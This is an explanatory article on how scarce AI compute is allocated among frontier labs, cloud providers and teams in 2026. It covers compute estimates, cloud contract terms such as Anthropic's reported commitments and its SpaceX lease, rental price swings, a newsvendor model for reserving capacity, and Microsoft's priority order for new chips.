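# How scarce AI compute is shared among labs, cloud providers and teams

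## What there is to share and who decides

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Developers often need more of it than they can get right away, and compute allocation means deciding who receives it and for what purpose. Chip manufacturers make some of these decisions, as do the cloud companies that rent out chips and, in some cases, governments. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bargain with suppliers for chips and then ration what they get among their own researchers, products and customers.

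### Chips, hours and equivalents

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. A language model is stored as a file of many billions of numbers. During inference, when the model produces an answer, the user's text is converted into numbers and the chips multiply these by the numbers in the file. During training, the chips do much the same with an enormous body of text and slightly adjust the numbers in the file after each batch.

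AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). Its rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for much AI work. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. People often call all of these chips GPUs.

A GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips, data centres and spending, estimated that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That is about 86 million GPU-hours at the low end of both ranges and almost 400 million at the high end. The total doesn't show how many chips ran at once, which affects how long training takes. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about ten years to accumulate 86 million GPU-hours, and the model would be obsolete by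 then.

Since an hour on one chip can be worth several on another, comparisons between fleets need a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) rates each chip by its peak speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second}}{1{,}979\ \text{trillion}}$$

Google's TPUv7, the example in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), equals about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 equals about two-thirds of an H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) places roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips on an Amazon campus in Indiana, or about 470,000 H100e.

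Peak speed is a poor guide to useful work, though. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that ordinary training runs at two Chinese developers achieved 15 to 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, achieved less. The H100e unit also ignores memory, which strongly affects inference speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put a year's growth in capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. A fleet's inference capacity can evidently grow much more than its H100e count suggests.

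### Training, experiments and inference

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips work on one calculation and exchange results after every step, so a slow link or a failed machine can delay them all. Developers therefore want their chips in one place with very fast connections. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and noted that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

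Experiments are smaller and far more numerous. Researchers test an idea at several scales before using it in a large run. They also generate synthetic data for later training and train models that the company never releases. Much of this work is intermittent, so chips sit idle between runs or while someone debugs a failed job.

Inference for customers, by contrast, uses a handful of chips, often in a single server or rack, to hold one copy of the model and answer many people in turn. A provider adds capacity by starting more copies, which don't need to exchange data with each other. Customers notice delays, and their demand rises and falls with the working day, so a provider either holds chips in reserve for the peak or lets people wait.

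Labs also run models for their own use. This internal inference includes generating training data and running the coding agents that researchers use. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's series. Some internal inference can wait until night, when customers are asleep. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of how leading developers will use their chips, separates the compute used to run AI agents that do research from the compute used for their experiments. This distinction makes sense because an agent that runs on few chips may start an experiment that needs thousands.

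The same chip can serve customers, run experiments or train models, so a lab has to decide how to divide its chips among these uses. A cluster that serves customers on Monday afternoon can run experiments on Monday night. But machines aren't always interchangeable. Those bought for serving may lack the fast network that a large training run requires. A model also has to fit into the combined memory of the chips that serve it, and older chips may have too little memory to make this worthwhile. Location matters too, because ten sites with 10,000 chips each are a poor substitute for one site with 100,000, and some customers need their data to stay in a particular country.

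Contracts can limit which chips a lab can reassign as much as cabling can. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models through larger companies' clouds, and Epoch AI points out that the lab may have no operational control over the chips running those models, and so no way to switch them to research. Estimates of a lab's compute change by around 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether these chips are counted as its own.

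### Four levels of decision

Before AI compute is used, chip manufacturers choose among chip designers, and cloud companies choose among labs. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* relayed a report from early 2026 that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had refused requests for extra production from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

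The developer's executives then divide its capacity between products for paying customers now and research on the models it hopes to sell later. Within research, each team chooses which of its jobs to run, and software called a scheduler assigns chips to them. At the last level, serving customers, a provider with more requests than capacity has to slow, cap or refuse some of them. *Sold Out*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), reports that in March 2026 Google told Meta it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy on Gemini, Google's family of models. This left Meta with less compute to divide among its own teams than it had wanted, and it told employees to use AI sparingly.

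A single firm may decide how compute is shared at every level. Google rents chips to Anthropic, supplies its own lab (Google DeepMind), and sells Gemini to the public. Giving more compute to any one of these can leave less for the others.

Every such decision has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of its neighbour Colossus 2. SpaceX's own AI lab, SpaceXAI, had been using those chips. Keeping them for its own experiments would have meant giving up the rent, a much larger sum than the electricity bill. The opportunity cost is harder to see inside a lab, where nobody puts a price on an experiment that starts a month late. It is close to zero when the chips being lent would otherwise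 have stood idle overnight.

### Who uses how much

Labs seldom publish how much compute they have. The best public figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which covers the five developers that Epoch believes had the most. The figures give the total capacity available to each lab at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference, including idle chips.

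| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power figure in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
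| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its data centres |

The researchers produce the ranges by simulation. For each uncertain input, such as the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, they choose a spread of plausible values. They then draw from all the spreads many times and report the middle 90 per cent of the results. The ranges are therefore only as reliable as these spreads, and the evidence behind the spreads varies widely between labs.

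Among the estimates of rented fleets, OpenAI's is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI acquired the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion. This gave 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the estimate based on power.

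OpenAI told its investors in a memo that its rival Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, or the two companies may account for their spending differently. Nobody outside the companies can say which explanation is right.

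The Google DeepMind estimate depends on how Google divides its compute. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100e in operation, and its parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business. If DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, they used 46 per cent overall, or about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI admits that those two percentages are largely guesswork, so OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in the table is too small to rely on. It is much safer to conclude that OpenAI had well over twice SpaceXAI's compute, even though the documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median than the table does, at 635,000. Epoch AI acknowledges similar guesswork in its estimate for Meta, whose systems for recommending posts and advertisements compete with its AI lab for the same chips.

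Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI had about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five labs together probably had under half. Manufacturers had sold some 20 million H100e by then. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two, in which case OpenAI's share is higher. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and models for video, biology or robotics probably account for much of the remainder. A lab that is short of chips can therefore still outbid these other users for a while. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 20 per cent between them and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

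It is harder to find out how a lab divides its own compute, and the most detailed public breakdown covers 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It spread a further expense for research compute over several years in its accounts, which Epoch AI, assuming two years, puts at perhaps $2 billion. Training and research together came to about $5 billion, but the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only around $500 million. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

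Denain and Wu later found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public: final runs made up 22.6 per cent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Three companies with wide error bars are too little evidence to establish an exact share, but they are enough to show that labs have more to choose between than serving customers and one giant training run. Most research and development compute went to other work, much of it in pieces that a manager could shrink or postpone. By 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

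### Why supply lags behind demand

The supply of AI compute is growing quickly for a heavy industry. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's series. Demand can grow even faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by May the price of a GPU-hour had risen by around 30 per cent that year. That month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included an estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply.

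New factories take years to build. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected that TSMC would not fully meet demand for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). In October 2026, TSMC announced one more plant for its 3-nanometre process, on which most new AI chips depend. Production there will start in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's call with investors. TSMC's second Arizona plant, where the building was already complete, will begin production in the third quarter of 2027. Money alone does not shorten these timelines much, since they hold despite TSMC's 2026 budget of $60 to $64 billion for plant and equipment, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

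Memory is a separate bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, which takes roughly three times as much silicon-wafer capacity as ordinary memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes the resulting shortages across industries and a risk of overcapacity later. That risk helps explain why manufacturers don't build for the highest forecast, since demand may have fallen by the time a plant ordered during a shortage opens.

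Finished chips then need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (Li, 2026) reported rising demand for grid capacity that August. Even when a site is ready, installation takes time. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out AI chips, once needed about three months between delivery and first revenue, and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of a new Nvidia system for months.

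A developer that needs more compute this quarter therefore has to get most of it from existing chips, often from a competitor. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other firm, yet it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

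## Reserving capacity from a cloud provider

A developer that rents chips has to arrange for most of them long before using them. How it fares in a shortage depends on the contracts it already holds, especially when they end, who can cancel them and whether they allow it to pass surplus chips to others.

### Forms of contract

Cloud companies rent out chips in several ways. An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, but the provider doesn't promise that chips will be available when the customer wants them. Spot capacity is cheaper because the provider can take it back at very short notice, though reports on the rental market also use "spot" for any short-term rental. A customer who reserves capacity contracts for a set number of chips over a fixed term and pays whether or not it uses them.

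The largest customers reserve a whole data centre or a large part of one, often before it is built. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London-based cloud company, $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts at a campus in West Virginia, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. The first chips there should come online in late 2027.

A lab may depend on several companies for its chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) described a Texas data centre that Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is developing. Lambda, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), is to lease the building and install Nvidia chips for Anthropic. Nvidia, also an investor in Lambda, has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. A delay at any of these companies can delay Anthropic's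 access to the chips.

### Terms that matter in a shortage

Early in the AI boom, a small company could rent a cluster from Amazon without a long commitment. By the second half of 2026, frontier labs had taken up most of the available chips, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Cloud providers had begun to demand multiyear contracts with upfront payments often as high as 30 per cent. Some also asked startups for a guarantor, who promises to pay if the startup can't.

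These demands make sense for a provider that has borrowed heavily to buy chips and needs years of rent to repay the loan. They also mean chips go to the customers with the best credit, who may not be the ones with the most valuable use for them. A startup might offer a higher hourly price than a large lab and still be turned down because the provider doubts the startup will exist in three years.

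A signed contract doesn't guarantee chips. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Journal that suppliers had announced and then cancelled many projects, or built much less than they had promised. Arcee, a startup that builds open models, lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. A buyer can protect itself by paying only for chips that have arrived and work, and by keeping the right to end the contract if they come late.

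Some contract terms limit where a lab can get compute. An exclusivity clause requires the lab to use one provider, even when that provider has run out. Under a right of first refusal, which is less restrictive, the lab must first offer its existing provider the chance to supply new capacity, but can go elsewhere if the provider declines. Rival suppliers are still at a disadvantage, because they may spend months on a proposal and then lose the business to the existing provider.

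Such clauses often come with an investment. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received a share of the labs' equity or revenue, and rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make switching providers costly for labs and affect other developers' access to compute.

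These relationships have since become more complicated. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* pointed out in October 2026. Both companies therefore gain from Anthropic's growth as investors, suppliers and resellers.

### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's compute

For years, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, under an exclusive arrangement. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres, and Microsoft (2025) set out new terms the same day. Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, according to a passage quoted by GeekWire. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made another large commitment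 to buy from Azure.

Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal that October, so it could no longer insist on being the first to bid. But in a joint statement, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The statement doesn't give the length of that commitment, so the annual amount is unclear.

OpenAI could now buy compute from any provider, but Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Microsoft (2026) confirmed this in February, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. The exclusivity covered "stateless" requests, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier ones, and these had to run on Azure even if they came through Amazon. A shortage at Azure could therefore have limited OpenAI's API sales even when OpenAI had chips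 available in another company's data centre.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they require. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and will collect a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap, so it can earn money from OpenAI's sales on other clouds without supplying the chips.

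### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic published much more about its contracts when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. US law requires this filing, a prospectus called an S-1. The main terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on default |
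| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026–May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
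| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda doesn't secure the building's lease in time; otherwise after a serious breach or missed delivery |

Two further deals, for chips from AMD and Google, bring the total to roughly $800 billion. That sum mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so it isn't the amount Anthropic owes. A September Reuters report on an earlier, confidential draft of the filing gives a better idea of the fixed part. Anthropic then expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and about 80 per cent of that either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

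Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic is bound by these obligations while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at $46 billion a year. But the company also held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

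Buying less would also have been risky. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute. It links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, before demand surged. When it has too little, it has to find more at short notice, which usually costs more per unit.

### Renting from a rival

Anthropic was short of compute in the spring of 2026, as the success of its coding product contributed to frequent outages. In late March its co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk to negotiate for chips owned by Musk's AI lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang. Meta debated the request and decided not to supply Anthropic for the time being, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Meta was also short of compute that spring.

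Musk agreed, and in early May Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a total of nearly $45 billion.

Anthropic had committed to only a small part of that sum. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which traced the terms through both companies' filings, either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic's commitment was therefore about six months, or at most $7.5 billion. Musk wrote that SpaceX requested the short term so it could take the chips back if its own needs grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

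The US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it should publish the contracts, which it would have to do if its business depended substantially on them. SpaceX replied that its business did not, partly because the clause let either side leave on 90 days' notice. It added that it could use the chips for its own models or, given the shortage, easily rent them to someone else.

That argument has become harder to sustain. A company that starts by renting spare chips to competitors can come to depend on the income more than it needs the chips for its own work. A customer that Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by late November SpaceX was earning over half its revenue from renting compute to those two companies. By then,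 Musk had pushed aside some internal AI projects.

The October filing shows that SpaceX and Anthropic had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, starting in December, when SpaceX was due to finish delivering the chips. They also postponed the first dates for giving notice to January and March 2027. If both agreements ended at the end of June 2027, Anthropic would pay about $22 billion from December, out of a possible $120.5 billion.

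The right to cancel helps Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX has the same right. When compute is scarce, SpaceX could give notice and rent the chips to a higher bidder, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon protect it much better against losing capacity, but it may have to pay for chips it doesn't need.

In November 2026, Anthropic executives reportedly told financial analysts that the SpaceX deal would not continue beyond mid-2027. Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX* traced this claim to a post on X by someone relaying the meeting. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. At a conference on 18 November, he claimed that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New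 Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced such an order.

Days later, SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for early 2027. Some newsletters reported that Anthropic had handed the chips back, but CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* noted that neither company had confirmed even a decision not to renew. Unless these chips are on a separate lease, the terms in the filing meant Anthropic couldn't leave before about April 2027 without SpaceX's agreement. The H200s equal only about 15 per cent of the chips the deal covered in June.

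### Rental prices in 2026

SemiAnalysis's note drew attention because it suggested that a long rise in rents had ended. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected the November figures, several of them from the data company Ornn's index of completed rental deals. The B200 and B300 in the table are Nvidia Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100 and H200.

| Period | What changed | Change | Reported by |
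|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | Price of a GPU-hour | Up about 30% | Epoch AI |
| Year to the second half of 2026 | H100 on a one-year contract | Up 60% | Hindustan Times, from SemiAnalysis |
| Late August to late November 2026 | B200 rents | Up 48% | Parekh |
| Mid-October to late November 2026 | B300 rents | Down 24% | Parekh, from Ornn |
| Early to late November 2026 | H200 rents | Down 16% | Parekh, from Ornn |
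| Early to late November 2026 | B200 rents | Down about 9% | Parekh, from Ornn |
| Late November 2026 | SpaceX's asking price for small Blackwell clusters | Down 20–35% | Parekh, from SemiAnalysis |

The rows cover different chips and contracts, so they can't be combined into one price series. An asking price can also fall while existing tenants keep paying the same. Still, in the B200 figures, November's decline reversed only part of the autumn's increase.

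SpaceX cut its asking price for a Blackwell chip in a small cluster from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was just bringing small customers' prices close to those Anthropic and Google already paid. Google's lease supports this explanation, since $920 million a month for 110,000 chips is about $11.50 an hour per chip. The explanation fits the H200s less well, because SpaceX offered them at about $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53.

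Musk's explanation was that rents were rising for large, complete clusters with the fast connections that training requires, and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商*. He has an obvious interest in denying a general fall in rents, but the claim is plausible because scattered small clusters are no substitute for one large site in training.

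More supply was coming. SemiAnalysis expected that a new US rule on remote access to chips would free some capacity that Chinese companies had been renting in Southeast Asia. JPMorgan had estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. Most of SpaceX's leases were short-term, so it had good reason to look for customers before those chips arrived.

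### How much to reserve

Prices like these affect how much capacity a company should reserve, partly by changing how much it can recover on chips it turns out not to need. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $4 under a one-year reservation. The company earns $10 from it if customers use it, and can resell it for $2.50 if they don't. It has to decide how many chips to reserve before it knows what demand will be.

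The easiest way to find the answer is to add chips one at a time. An extra chip gains the company $6 an hour if demand is high enough to use it, and loses $1.50 an hour if it isn't. Let $p$ be the probability that demand is too low to use that chip. The company should reserve it as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$(1-p)\times 6 > p\times 1.50$$

This is true whenever $p$ is below 0.8. The company should therefore reserve enough to meet demand in 80 per cent of possible outcomes, which is the 80th percentile of demand. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The general formula is:

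$$\text{percentile to cover} = \frac{\text{earnings when used} - \text{cost}}{\text{earnings when used} - \text{resale price}}$$

If the company thinks demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, it should reserve 18,000, which is 3,000 more than average demand, because a missing chip costs four times as much as a spare one. It will then have chips left over four times out of five, so a surplus is poor evidence that somebody made a mistake.

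If the resale price falls to $1, the company loses $3 an hour on each spare chip. The best amount to reserve drops to the 67th percentile of demand (6/9), or about 16,700 chips. A company that has already signed for 18,000 still has to pay for all of them, around 1,300 more than it would now choose.

During a shortage, resale prices rise. After a 60 per cent rise in rents, a chip reserved at $4 might resell for $6.40. A surplus chip then makes a profit, so the formula sets no upper limit and the company should reserve as many chips as it can get. In 2026 some companies reserved more than they needed as a hedge against running short. This added to the demand that was pushing up rents, which made reserving more attractive to everyone else.

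The formula treats the resale price as fixed, but companies tend to have spare chips at the same time, such as when demand for AI products disappoints or a new generation of chips arrives. They then compete for tenants, so the resale price falls just when they need to resell. A careful buyer would use the price it expects to get in a bad year, which will often be much lower than today's rent.

Other contract terms also change how much the company should reserve. If the provider forbids resale, the company recovers nothing on a spare chip and should cover only the 60th percentile. If the contract instead allows exit on 90 days' notice, a company that learns at the start of the year that a chip is surplus and gives notice right away bears the loss for only a quarter of the year. The average loss falls from $1.50 to about 38 cents an hour, and the company should cover up to the 94th percentile.

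Providers charge extra for contracts that customers can cancel, so it makes sense to use cheaper, fixed contracts for demand that is almost certain and cancellable ones for the rest. Anthropic's arrangements look roughly like this, with long commitments to Google and Amazon and a shorter one to SpaceX. But the SpaceX lease is very large for supplementary capacity, and Anthropic may have signed it mainly because nobody else had that many chips in May.

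A frontier lab can also give surplus chips to its researchers. If the lab values that work at $3.50 an hour, it loses only 50 cents an hour on each chip that customers don't need, so it should reserve enough to cover the 92nd percentile of demand. A startup with one product and no large research programme can't do this, so it should reserve less, even with the same prices and the same uncertainty about demand.

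Falling prices for AI products have the opposite effect. If the company earned $6 from a GPU-hour instead of $10, the answer would drop to the 57th percentile. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent between late August and late November. Earnings per GPU-hour need not fall as much, because more efficient models can produce more tokens an hour on each chip.

The formula also maximises average profit, which is the wrong goal for a company that one bad year could destroy. Noah Shinn, who runs the AI assistant startup Instinct, has described struggling to decide whether to buy compute now for the 100 million users he might have later. Although Instinct had just raised $1 billion, he could still lose the company by overestimating demand.

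### How startups get chips

Smaller developers often need chips for a much shorter time than providers want to rent them. In 2025 a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $4 an hour per GPU, the run would have cost about $700,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would have cost $12.6 million, and a 30 per cent upfront payment would have been $3.8 million.

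Y Combinator responded by opening a cluster for its startups in July 2026. Other investors reserve chips and rent them to the companies they back, or guarantee those companies' contracts. This works because an investor with many startups can keep a cluster in use as one training run ends and another begins, and because it has better credit than any of them. The drawback is that a startup's access to compute then depends partly on who its investors are.

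Radical Ventures, another investment firm, has a small team that tracks available chips and negotiates with cloud providers. Its head, David Katz, sometimes tells providers about a startup before Radical has decided to invest, to make sure there will be capacity if it does.

Brokers look for chips that larger buyers have overlooked. One broker, San Francisco Compute, inspects data centres and rents out their capacity, sometimes in small blocks. Its chief technology officer has travelled as far as Manila to find machines, and one promising site in rural America turned out to be what looked like a converted chicken coop. Inspection matters because some desperate startups have signed with providers that had weak security or unreliable equipment.

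More of this supply now comes from other startups, some of which expected demand that never arrived and had to resell their leftover capacity. Several have been trying to resell it quietly, according to brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Their spare capacity comes in the small blocks that startups tend to need, and if Musk is right, rents for such blocks were falling in November 2026.

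## Choosing whom to serve when capacity runs short

A supplier that can't serve every customer has a harder choice if it also sells AI products and runs its own lab, because it could use the same chips itself.

### How Microsoft divides new chips

Microsoft rents out chips through Azure, sells AI assistants under the Copilot name and does its own AI research. In January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company used new GPUs first to meet growing demand for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside office software such as Word and Excel, and GitHub Copilot, which writes code. Research and product development came next, and Azure customers got the rest.

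Hood also said that Azure would have grown by over 40 per cent, rather than 39 per cent, if it had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters. "Over 40" could mean 41 or 55, so investors couldn't tell how much Azure business Microsoft had given up. She suggested that they read the company's Azure forecasts as a guide to how much capacity it was allocating to Azure.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended this order by pointing to lifetime value, the total profit a company expects from a customer over the years. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $5 from an Azure customer or $4 from Copilot subscribers. If a slow Copilot would make some subscribers cancel, costing Microsoft $3 in later profit, the hour is worth $7 in Copilot. Azure customers can leave too, so the argument only works if Copilot's customers are more likely to leave, or more valuable if they stay.

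In April an analyst asked Hood for a general framework for dividing new capacity between customers and Microsoft's own products. She didn't offer one, but said Microsoft was trying to balance the two and that she expected the pressure between them to persist. The company thought it would be short of capacity at least through the end of 2026. In July, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company, noted that officials had given no new figure for how capacity was split between Microsoft's own products and its biggest Azure customers.

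Azure's growth sped up even though it came last. Its revenue growth rose to 40 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 43 per cent in the second. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports 48 per cent in the third and a forecast of 49 to 50 per cent for the fourth. Microsoft attributed the second quarter's result partly to using its chips more efficiently and installing new ones sooner. Giving Azure a larger share of the chips would also have raised its revenue, and we can't separate these explanations from the growth figures alone.

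Microsoft also has to choose among its Azure customers. In January, OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion that business customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future. Yet in the year to June, nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers other than the developers of frontier models, and Nadella wants to keep it that way. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told investors in October that selling a lot of capacity to about four customers was not a business, though he would still take large orders at the right price. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over that quarter after its expenses and investments, so it can afford to turn down orders that a neocloud with large loans to repay might have to accept.

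### When the supplier competes with its customer

Meta has bought access to Google's AI models, although the two companies compete in AI and, as Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models* points out, in online advertising. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had refused that March to supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to The Straits Times' summary, *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports*. Google limited several other customers as well, but Meta was affected most because its demand was exceptionally high. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify its account.

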